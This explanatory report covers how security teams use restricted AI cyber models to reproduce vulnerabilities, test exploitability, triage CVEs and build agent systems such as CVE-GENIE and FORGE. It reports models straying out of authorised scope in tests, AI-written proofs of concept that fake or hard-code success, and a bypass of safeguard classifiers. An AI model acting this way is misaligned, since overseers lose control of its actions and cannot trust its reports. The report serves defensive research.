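# How security teams use restricted AI models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test exploitability in controlled environments

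## What is being tested, and what makes an AI model restricted?

Security testing means looking for weaknesses in software and finding out what an attacker could do with them, so that the owner can fix them first. Such a weakness, called a vulnerability, is a flaw in software or configuration that could let someone break a security rule, for instance by reading another customer's records. People have tested software by hand and with automated tools for decades, but during 2026 AI models became so good at it that their makers stopped offering the full ability to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep some models, or less restricted versions of them, for defenders they have vetted. Google gave vetted defenders first use of its Gemini 4 Argon in September, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). These are usually called restricted models, which is somewhat confusing because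 the restriction is on who may use them. The general-access version is open to any customer and has the standard safeguards on.

Restricted models matter most after someone suspects a flaw and before anyone fixes it. A hypothetical example illustrates this stage.

### One flaw, from discovery to retest

Suppose a printing company runs a website where customers upload photographs. The site opens each photograph with a parser, code that reads a file and sorts its contents into parts the program can use. In this image format, a photograph can include a caption, preceded by two bytes that give its length. The parser sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in as many bytes as the stated length. The programmer forgot to check that this length is no more than 256. If a file gives a length of 4,000, the parser fills the 256 bytes and overwrites the next 3,744 bytes of memory.

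Someone might discover this by reading the code, or by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the parser huge numbers of damaged files and checks for crashes. Both methods miss some flaws. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video decoder, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Once a vulnerability becomes public, it usually gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

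The next step is reproduction, which means making the reported vulnerability occur on demand in a test copy of the affected software. The tester installs the same version of the parser on a separate machine, writes a file with 4,000 in its length field, and opens it, and the program crashes. That file is a proof of concept, meaning any input or program that demonstrates a vulnerability, whether it causes a simple crash or carries out a full attack. The machine should be a controlled environment, which is an isolated test system that limits network access, credentials and actions, and records what happens.

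The printing company will want to know whether an attacker could do more than crash the site. Exploitability testing, or exploit validation, means finding out by trial whether an attacker can benefit from the vulnerability in a given configuration. Here the tester checks what is stored in the 3,744 bytes that get overwritten. They may hold only the text of another caption, or they may include a return address, the location where the processor continues after the copying. In that case, an attacker who picks the right 4,000 bytes can make the processor run the attacker's own instructions. A file that does this is an exploit, a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something.

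The one-line patch rejects any file with a caption length above 256. Real patches can be just as small. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) found that the fix for a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD added a single condition among lines about 27 years old.

To retest the program, the tester opens the crashing file again, then files with lengths of 256, 257 and 65,535 (the largest number that two bytes can hold), then a batch of ordinary photographs to check that they still work. Running only the exploit isn't enough, because exploits often depend on exact positions in memory. Almost any change to a program can shift those positions, so the exploit may fail on the new version even though the overflow is still there.

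### Four claims that need different evidence

A headline that an AI model "found a vulnerability" may rest on any of these:

1. The code looks wrong. A reader can see that the parser never compares the length with 256. Some other part of the program may already turn away long captions, though, and then no file can trigger the fault.
2. An input makes the code fail. The crashing file proves this much.
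3. The failure gives an attacker some control. The tester can choose, say, the value that lands in the return address.
4. The attack works with the normal protections on. Compilers can place a secret value beside the return address and halt the program if it changes. Operating systems load programs at random addresses. A sandbox limits what a program can reach even after an attacker has taken it over. A tester who switched all of this off to get the exploit running has yet to show that the live site is in danger from it.

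A crash can be serious on its own. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it, and OpenBSD is used to run firewalls. But Anthropic listed a much stronger result alongside it, in which its model, Claude Mythos Preview, chained several Linux vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

In its Firefox experiment, which Willison quotes, Anthropic counted partial control separately from working exploits. The task was to turn known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs scripts on web pages, into exploits. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 more cases it reached only "register control", meaning that it could set a value in one of the small slots where the processor holds the numbers it is working on. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two exploits in several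 hundred attempts. The target was the JavaScript shell, a stand-alone program that runs the engine without the browser, so the 181 successes do not show that a web page could have taken over a Firefox user's computer.

A flaw in Chrome shows how many steps can remain between control and a complete attack. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes CVE-2026-15903, which OpenAI's restricted model GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. As in the related caption flaw, the problem involved how a program handled numbers. V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a script then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could wrongly assume the position was inside the list and omit the usual bounds check. An attacker could then read or overwrite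 memory belonging to other objects. V8 confines this kind of damage to its own sandbox, and escaping that sandbox generally takes a second vulnerability. GPT-5.6-Cyber found one, but an attacker would still have to get past the browser's sandbox as well.

### Permission and disclosure

When the printing company's tester opens the exploit for the caption flaw on a test copy, that is a test, but a stranger who uploads the same file to the live site is committing an intrusion, which is a crime in most countries. Under the main American and British statutes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Computer Misuse Act 1990, liability depends largely on whether the person had authorisation and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technique was.

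Testers therefore work within an authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions the owner has permitted. The printing company might allow attacks on the test copy and the upload page but exclude its payment system and anything that deletes orders. The same rule applies to red teaming, in which testers imitate an attacker to see whether the defences hold. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. It also bans some activities for every user, including denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

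The printing company's permission covers only its own machines. If thousands of other sites use the same parser, publishing the exploit would endanger all of them. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the vulnerability privately to the maintainer and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. OpenAI reported the V8 flaws to Google this way. For vulnerabilities that still had no fix in April, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the written details. A hash doesn't reveal the details, but once they are published, anyone can check that they match it.

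### Capability, refusals and classifiers

A model receives the text of a request and perhaps some files, which is often too little to tell a defender from an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer preparing a patch or from someone looking for a way into a system. Such work is dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack.

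The outcome of such a request depends first on the model's capability, meaning what it can do when it attempts the task. In December 2025 OpenAI defined "High" cyber capability as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A capable model may still refuse the request because of its training. Separate programs called safeguard classifiers also screen requests and answers, and block or reroute those they flag as risky.

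A refusal by the model and a block by the system look much alike to the user. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows both in response to one request, for a proof of concept against a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. With default access to GPT-5.5, the user might get a notice that the system had flagged the chat, or the model might decline to write the exploit and offer something safer, such as a scanner for affected versions. A user with OpenAI's approval got a deliberately vulnerable server and an exploit to run against it. When the next request was to run the exploit on a live domain, GPT-5.5 declined, even for the approved user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the restricted model, wrote the tool and tried it on the local server. The prompt didn't show who owned the domain, so the model could not confirm permission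 from the conversation. To address this, OpenAI verifies account holders and monitors what they do.

A blocked request is poor evidence that the request was dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin for Claude Fable 5, its general-access model of June 2026, was much larger than at any earlier launch. When the classifiers caught a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but this figure covers all users and probably understates the rate for security teams. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier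 that stopped their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

A restricted model can differ from its general-access counterpart in any of these layers. Sometimes only the safeguards differ. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November pair as one model too. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's current programme for defenders, offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen ordinary users' requests.

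OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to score higher on every test of skill.

A test that OpenAI built from requests for advanced work, such as exploit chains and authentication bypass, shows how much each change matters. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with the classifiers removed, as they are in Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had retrained, completed 95.0%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. For this kind of request, then, nearly all the resistance came from the model's training. The test measures how often a model responds, not whether its exploit works, and it does not cover the more ordinary defensive work, such as malware analysis and checking patches, for which OpenAI recommends Blue.

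Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release with the safeguards it had at the time. In April there was no public version. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. OpenAI has trained models specifically for security work, though the gain can be modest. GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised version of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI rates both at "Critical", its top level of cyber capability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber is better at most cyber tasks. Riley reports that Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found the two broadly comparable except on long multistep tasks.

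Training can also make a restricted model stricter in one respect and more permissive in others. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Riley reports a test that surrounded a hard assignment with tempting, easily compromised services. Without any safety instructions, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic warns verified users that its models may still refuse, and its classifiers may still block, work that their tier allows.

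### Timeline for 2026

- 5 February: OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that eases safeguards for verified defenders.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing's partners and over 40 other organisations.
- 7 May: OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure.
- 10 August: OpenAI divides Daybreak into Blue, for general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and Red, for specially trained ones.
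- 5 November: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations and its twin, Fable 5.2, to everyone.

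## Why do defenders need working exploits and simulated attacks?

Most security teams know of more vulnerabilities than they can fix, and the backlog is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a running count of the public catalogue, lists 17,223 new CVEs for November 2026, up from 3,009 a year earlier. The 2026 total reached 109,348 by 5 December, more than twice the 47,801 for 2025. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) had given a median forecast of 59,427 for the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026).

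Attackers exploit very few published vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, added 495 CVEs to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months, down from 2.7% in late 2023. The ratio is rough, because an attack in 2026 may use a flaw published in 2019. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate such a ratio, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. In *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, Heaton (2026) compared 400,837 published vulnerabilities with 1,733 confirmed as exploited, or 0.4%. Neither figure includes attacks that nobody noticed. Still, a team that treats every finding as urgent will spend nearly all its effort on flaws that no one attacks.

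### What a team can learn without an exploit

The simplest check is a version scan, which compares the software on a company's machines with the versions that advisories list as affected. It is quick and generally safe to run on live systems. For the printing company, it would show whether the faulty parser is installed, but not whether a long caption can reach it. Some suppliers add a fix to an old release without changing its main version number, so the scan can flag a patched machine as vulnerable.

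Scans also miss flaws. Many scanners rely on the US National Vulnerability Database, and Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* puts the average delay before a flaw appears there at 15 days. According to the security firm Empirical Security, at least 1,983 CVE numbers were public elsewhere on 5 October 2026 but had no record in the official list. Flaws in code that the printing company wrote for its own use will probably never get a CVE number.

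The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs and how much damage could follow. Scores from 7.0 are "high" and from 9.0 "critical". Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* describes CVSS as answering one question, "How bad could this be in theory?" Many companies fix everything scored 7.0 or above, which in November alone would have meant 7,995 CVEs on Epoch AI's count. Heaton found evidence of exploitation for only 626 of the 54,012 flaws scored 9.0 or higher. Fixing only flaws scored 7.0 or above would also have missed 188 of the 1,733 exploited flaws. It probably missed more at the time, since Heaton used current scores and these tend to be revised upwards.

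The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone, somewhere, will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days, using clues such as the vendor, the type of flaw and whether exploit code exists. FIRST publishes the scores daily. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the June 2026 version scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous version, on a measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1.0. Empirical's staff helped create EPSS, so this assessment is not independent.

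EPSS often lags behind exploitation. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that 275 exploited CVEs, 22.4% of those it examined, had no EPSS score before the exploitation became known. Only 19.9% ever passed 0.5, according to the summary in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026). The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a low probability can still rank high. CVE-2025-68613 scored just 0.035 a week after publication, which put it in the top 5%. By day 30 its score was 0.638.

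EPSS treats the existence of exploit code as a sign of danger without running the code, and much of what people post is worthless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written proofs of concept are now common for high-profile flaws. VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject a repository because it contains no exploit code. Empirical says version 5 of EPSS is better at sorting this material.

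The third reference is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept since November 2021. An entry means that attackers have used the flaw, which is much stronger evidence than a forecast. But CISA can list a flaw only after someone has been attacked, and the entry's date is the listing date, which may be long after the attacks began. The catalogue is also incomplete. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 flaws newly added to its own list on decoy machines, and Garrity found only 12 of the 61 in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck has an interest in promoting its larger list, but the attacks on its decoys are direct evidence of exploitation.

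Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested how useful EPSS and CVSS scores would be to a team that could examine only 5% of new flaws. They took 38,368 CVEs published between March and December 2025, reconstructed their scores from 30 days after publication, and listed the top 1,919 under each system. Over the following 180 days, 40 of the CVEs entered the KEV catalogue. The EPSS list included 16 of them, the CVSS list included 5, and 21 were on neither list.

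CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws had the same score. Of its 1,919 places, 1,678 went to flaws tied at 9.8, so publication date (earliest first) determined most of the selections. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only 9. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, CVSS instead did better than EPSS, catching 4 of 11 compared with 3, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The study used the older version of EPSS, and the gaps in KEV also affect its results.

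### What a working exploit adds

None of these methods examines how the printing company has set up its own server. If a tester takes over a copy of that server with the same settings as the live one, the caption flaw goes to the top of the queue, whatever its score. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that sorting real threats from the rest is harder than finding the flaws. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells models for the job, but the figures on exploitation also support it.

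*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) shows that CVSS and EPSS scores do little to predict whether an exploit will work. Its system of AI agents tried to exploit 603 published flaws and at least triggered about 68% of them, with much the same rate for flaws with high and low scores. This isn't really a failure of EPSS, which forecasts what attackers will do, because attackers ignore many flaws they could use. The system also ran its exploits on small applications that it had built around the vulnerable package and designed to let an attack succeed. A success therefore shows that the package has a usable flaw, but a company would still have to test its own configuration.

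Exploits also help persuade maintainers to fix flaws. If someone else maintains the parser, the printing company needs that person to act, and the maintainer may have many other reports to read, some of them wrong. With a photograph that crashes the parser, the maintainer can confirm the flaw in seconds, and often that is enough. A full exploit is useful when the maintainer accepts the bug but disputes that it is serious, or wants to delay the fix until the next planned release.

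After the fix arrives, the tester needs to know whether it removes the flaw or only blocks one way to reach it. Suppose the maintainer had put the length check in the code for the upload page and left the parser unchanged. The malicious file would fail on the upload page, but a customer who emailed the same photograph to the order desk could still crash the parser. A tester with a working exploit can send it by every route to the parser. In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation patched Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j, then found that the patch failed in some less common configurations. It had to issue a second CVE and another release within days.

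Some machines will stay unpatched for a while, and a team wants to know if anyone is attacking them. Detection rules look for signs of an attack in network traffic or logs. A team can write these rules from the text of an advisory, and the default version of GPT-5.5 offered to help with that when it declined to write the React exploit. But a team working from an advisory has to guess what the attack looks like. A rule that triggers on a caption length of exactly 4,000 would miss an attacker who used 3,000. With an exploit, the team can record a real attack, write the rule from the recording, then change the exploit and check whether the rule still detects it. Peterson describes VulnCheck's researchers doing this with exploits they write themselves and run on targets they have built.

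FORGE offers some evidence that exploits improve detection rules. When its attacks went beyond triggering the flaw to stealing data or running code, the resulting rules matched the recorded behaviour more closely than rules from shallower attacks (p = 0.035, which is modest evidence). Of its rules for Snort, a program that inspects network traffic, 93.4% raised no false alarms on harmless traffic. However, Shaikh generated that traffic artificially, and real customer traffic is more unusual.

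A team can also use the exploit to test its existing protections. The printing company may run its parser under an account that can't read customer records, behind a firewall that inspects uploads. If the exploit takes over the parser but can't go any further, the company has some reason to wait and patch overnight instead of shutting the site down at noon. If it can go further, the company can add a firewall rule and run the exploit again. OpenAI lists such temporary rules among the uses of its models, as a way to reduce exposure while the permanent fix rolls out.

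Red teaming also tests the staff. The printing company's red team might start with the caption exploit, move from the web server towards the order database, and see when the staff notice and whether they cut off the right machine. Staff may have very little time. Tomlinson and Valerio (2026), writing for Google Cloud, report a median of 22 seconds between one intruder getting in and handing the access to another group. Such an exercise doesn't always need a new exploit. A red team can begin with an ordinary employee's password, and tools such as CALDERA already automate many of the steps that attackers take once inside. The exploit matters most when the company wants to test the way in as well as the response.

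### An illustrative triage calculation

Suppose a scan of the printing company's systems produces 1,000 findings, and 100 of them are exploitable there. These numbers are illustrative.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 findings are exploitable. A reviewer reads the code and settings behind each finding and flags 80% of the exploitable ones, but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. The reviewer has then flagged 170 findings, of which 80, or 47%, are exploitable. Separately, a tester tries to exploit all 1,000 findings on a faithful copy of the systems and succeeds with 60.

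| Group | Findings | Exploitable | Share exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flagged | 170 | 80 | 47% |
| Reviewer cleared | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Exploit worked | 60 | 60 | nearly 100% |
| Exploit failed | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |

A successful exploit is strong evidence that a finding is exploitable. In this example, it raises the probability from 10% to near certainty, provided that the copy matches the live system and the tester checks what the attack achieved. A failed attempt only lowers the probability to 4.3%, which makes it weak evidence that the finding is safe. Here, the findings that the reviewer cleared are less likely to be exploitable than the ones the tester couldn't exploit.

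More generally, let *p* be the share of findings that are exploitable and *s* the share of those that the tester exploits. If the test never reports a false success, the share still exploitable among the failures is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). Here that is 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4%. If a better tester or model raised *s* from 60% to 95%, the share would drop to about 0.6%, and a failure would become useful evidence that a flaw isn't exploitable. But nobody can measure *s* on a real system without already knowing which flaws are exploitable.

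Most teams would combine the two methods and test only the 170 flagged findings. If the tester again succeeds with 60% of the exploitable ones, 48 are confirmed and 122 remain unconfirmed, of which 32 (26%) are exploitable. Closing those 122 because "the exploit didn't work" would be a serious mistake. The same caution applies when an exploit stops working after a patch.

### When patching first makes more sense

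For many flaws, a team should install the fix without testing exploitability first. If the supplier has released an update and installing it means a restart, that may take less time than building a faithful test copy of the system. A failed exploit would rarely justify leaving the update off, because it is weak evidence that the flaw can't be exploited. Testing can change the decision mainly when patching is expensive or impossible, as with a factory controller that can't stop until the spring, or a flaw that has no fix yet. Updates also bundle many fixes together. Empirical Security counted 1,408 Microsoft CVEs in a single monthly release in 2026, more than in all of 2025, and a company that installs the updates for its products doesn't need to know which of those flaws an attacker could use.

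American policy already works this way. In June 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to decide how urgently to patch a flaw based on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they would gain (CISA, 2026). The shortest deadline is three days, according to Garrity. The deadline applies even if an agency hasn't exploited its own system. In some cases, the agency must also check whether someone broke in before the patch, and a good detection rule would help with that.

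Speed is the other argument for patching first. Among flaws that attackers do use, many come under attack almost at once:

- CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) followed 332 exploited CVEs and found the first attack within a day of publication for 36%, and between the second and seventh day for another 27%.
- Rapid7, another security company, found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.
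- Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, which means that attacks began, on average, before there was a patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Garrity's median time from a CVE's publication to its addition to VulnCheck's list is much longer, at 80 days, though down from 120 in 2025. That figure includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting years after publication, while CrowdSec detects only the attacks its rules cover. Garrity also found that about 200 CVEs were exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in earlier periods. So the early attacks are fast, but their number hasn't yet surged as the number of CVEs has.

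Defenders are slower than attackers, and their median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Releasing a patch can itself help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework built to do this. Attackers may not even need the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the bug, before the public patch came out. If defenders spend a week proving that a flaw is dangerous, attackers may use it in that time. But a patch can't help with attacks that come before it exists. Garrity found that 23% of newly listed flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published. For those flaws, detection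 rules and temporary protections matter most.

Any exploit a defender writes could leak. Tenable found a public proof of concept for only 2.6% of 63,862 CVEs issued between January 2024 and September 2025. For most flaws, defenders have no public exploit to reuse, and a leaked one would give attackers something that isn't freely available. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) identified published exploit code as one of the clearest signs that a flaw will be widely attacked. A team can reduce this risk by building only the smallest proof of concept it needs to answer its question.

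## How does an AI model reproduce a vulnerability and test whether it is exploitable?

To reproduce a flaw, an AI model has to work as an agent, with a surrounding program that lets it run commands and read files, shows it the output, and prompts it for the next step. The steps are much like a human tester's. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes them for CVE-GENIE, a research system that divides the work among several agents. One of the paper's examples is CVE-2024-4340, a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that splits database queries into parts. A very deeply nested query makes a function in the library call itself repeatedly until Python stops it with an error, which can crash the program that uses the library.

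### From the advisory to a proof of concept

CVE-GENIE first collects the CVE entry, the advisory, the patch and the source code of a vulnerable version. The sqlparse flaw, for example, affects every version before 0.5.0, so the system downloads 0.4.4, the last vulnerable release. One agent then summarizes the material for the others, because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once.

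The patch helps because it shows which lines the maintainer changed. Ullah and colleagues took 15 CVEs that CVE-GENIE could reproduce reliably and ran the system again with less information. It reproduced 11 without the advisory, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the short description in the CVE entry. These were easy cases, so missing information probably reduces success more on hard ones.

Next, the vulnerable software has to be rebuilt. One agent, with read-only access to the project's files, writes down what a correct installation should look like. A second agent installs the software, and a third, called a critic, checks the logs for mistakes. Installing sqlparse took one command, but for CVE-2024-5129, a vulnerability in a web application called Lunary, the agent had to set up a database, write a configuration file, create the tables, start the server and check that it responded.

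The model then needs a hypothesis about what triggers the flaw. For the printing company's parser, the hypothesis might be that any caption length above 256 causes the overflow. This predicts an overflow at 257 and none at 256, so the agent can test it with two files. When CVE-GENIE had only the one-sentence description of the sqlparse flaw, it found the parsing function in the source code and guessed that deep nesting would exhaust it. Its first run didn't produce a working input, but a second run, started from scratch, did. The two runs together took 20 minutes and cost $4.50.

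After a failed attempt, the agent has to work out whether its attack was wrong or it only made a mistake in the code. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Cve2PoC, a system designed around this distinction. After each attempt, a model separately scores how well the code ran and how promising the attack looks. The system then repairs or rewrites the code if the code is at fault, or goes back to planning if the attack looks wrong.

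Cve2PoC's first attempt on one flaw in a JavaScript package reached the vulnerable code but didn't have the intended effect, so the system adjusted the input. The second attempt couldn't load the package, and the next two made no progress. The system then changed its plan and switched to a ready-made environment, where the fifth attempt worked. When Liu and colleagues removed the planning stage, the success rate on 387 JavaScript flaws fell from 82.9% to 53.7%, and most of the failures came from pursuing the wrong attack.

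When an attempt seems to work, an automatic check accepts or rejects it. The tester then repeats the attempt against the patched version, where it should fail. One run may not be enough, because some flaws appear only when two parts of a program happen to act in a particular order. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes running each proof of concept ten times on the patched build. If a flaw causes a crash in 30% of runs and the patch did nothing, ten runs in a row without a crash would happen only 3% of the time. For a flaw that causes a crash in 10% of runs, they would happen 35% of the time, and the tester would need about 34 runs without a crash for the same confidence.

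### How the automatic check works and how it can fail

Testers use an automatic check, called an oracle, to determine whether an attempt succeeded. They need one because a model's own report of success is unreliable, and few teams have time to read the logs of hundreds of attempts. An oracle may check for a crash, for a secret that only a successful attack could reveal, or for a difference in behavior between the vulnerable and patched versions.

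A crash detector watches for the program to stop with an error. Testers often build the software with a sanitizer, extra code that checks memory accesses and stops the program at the first bad one. Without a sanitizer, a caption that is one byte too long might overwrite something unimportant and cause no crash. But a crash detector can't detect a flaw like Lunary's, which let a stranger delete other people's data without logging in while the server kept running normally. For that flaw, CVE-GENIE's check added a record to the database, ran the exploit, and then looked for the record.

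A crash detector can also accept a crash that the vulnerability didn't cause. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) examined a proof of concept for a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaw involves a malformed message that arrives over a network connection. Instead of sending such a message, the proof of concept passed an invalid value directly to one of the library's functions. This can crash any version of OpenSSL, and it crashed the patched one.

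A secret file gives stronger evidence that an exploit works. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, each test system contains a newly generated secret that the agent can't guess or recall from training. The agent should be able to read it only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have. But it might get the secret without exploiting the intended flaw, by finding a copy in a log, reading a file whose permissions were set wrongly, or using a different flaw. This test also doesn't work for flaws that can only crash a program.

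CVE-GENIE also uses a secret string, but its check is weaker. One agent writes a script that runs the exploit, tests whether it worked, and prints the string if it did. The string is the same every time, so printing it shows only that the script's own test passed. The first script for sqlparse searched the whole output for the error's name, so a program that just printed that name would have passed. After a critic agent objected, the second script checked that the installed version was vulnerable and that the error came from the relevant file in sqlparse.

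Comparing the vulnerable and patched versions exposed the OpenSSL mistake, but this method doesn't work for a flaw that has no patch yet. A bad proof of concept can also pass the comparison. A new release often contains unrelated changes, and one of these may stop the proof of concept before it reaches the flaw. A proof of concept that only read the version number and reported success on the old version would also pass.

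If the attack still works on the patched version, the proof of concept may be wrong. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) notes that the patch may instead be incomplete, or that the agent may have found a different flaw. The maintainer would want to hear about either.

Chen's audit suggests that bad oracles are a serious problem in this research. It covers 102 cases from an earlier AI system, each with a script meant to reproduce a particular CVE. In 58 of them, the script contained the number of a different CVE. Chen then ran 30 cases that had shown some sign of success against patched builds, and the sign still appeared in 20. The built-in oracles had declared success in 17 of the 30, but only 6 of those 17 passed the comparison. The oracles also missed 4 of the 10 cases that did pass. When Chen gave the programs harmless input, 7 of the 16 clear results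 still showed the supposed flaw.

These rates are uncertain because all the cases came from one collection. Some of the "patched" builds may also have still been vulnerable, because they relied on old package sources that no longer offered the fix. Even so, the OpenSSL case and others like it are plain errors.

Newer benchmarks combine several checks. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) replays each proof of concept on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions, and then a language model judges whether the evidence matches the intended flaw. *PoC-Gym* (2026), which tested 20 Java flaws, also traced whether the program ran the known vulnerable code. The tracing caught proofs of concept that appeared valid when run but had only simulated the flaw or hard-coded the result.

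FORGE, the system Shaikh used to test 603 published flaws, relies on a language model to judge whether an exploit worked. The model bases its verdict on the agent's commands, the responses and the files on the server, not on the agent's own account of how well it did. An audit of 91 verdicts found that 92.3% were valid. However, the audit matched rules against the logs and the judging model's own summary, so it was not fully independent.

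### Testing how far the flaw can go

Once the agent can trigger the flaw, it can try to use it to do something harmful, such as reading customer records. For the caption flaw, the tester might first switch off the protections on the test copy to see whether the overflow gives an attacker any control. If it does, the tester switches them back on one at a time and records which one stops the attack. The last run should use the same settings as the live site. If only random memory addresses stop the exploit, the printing company knows to check that every server has them switched on.

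Exploiting a flaw can be much harder than triggering it. *ExploitGym* gives the agent an input that already triggers the vulnerability, and the agent must produce an exploit that runs code. Against modern software, it generally has to combine several partial abilities, such as reading and overwriting memory, to get past one protection after another.

FORGE records partial progress on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 1, the input triggers the flaw. At level 2, the attacker gains something significant, such as private data, and level 3 is full compromise. Of the 603 flaws, 81 stopped at level 1, 295 reached level 2 and 33 reached level 3. Shaikh capped some types of flaw at level 2, including path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. A security team can learn more from this scale than from a pass or a fail, but FORGE got these results on deliberately easy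 targets.

### What the research systems achieved

In two further studies, agents had to do more of the work themselves. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried 20 existing agents on three web flaws, then tested the best three on 80 flaws with three different models. The same team later built Cve2PoC. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the CVE number of a flaw in a router, camera or similar device. The agents had to find the device's software and get it running before they could attack it.

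| System or study | Models | What the agents started with | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE | o3 and o4-mini | CVE entry, public source code | 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) |
| Cve2PoC, SecBench.js | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Description, vulnerable JavaScript package | 82.9% of 387 CVEs |
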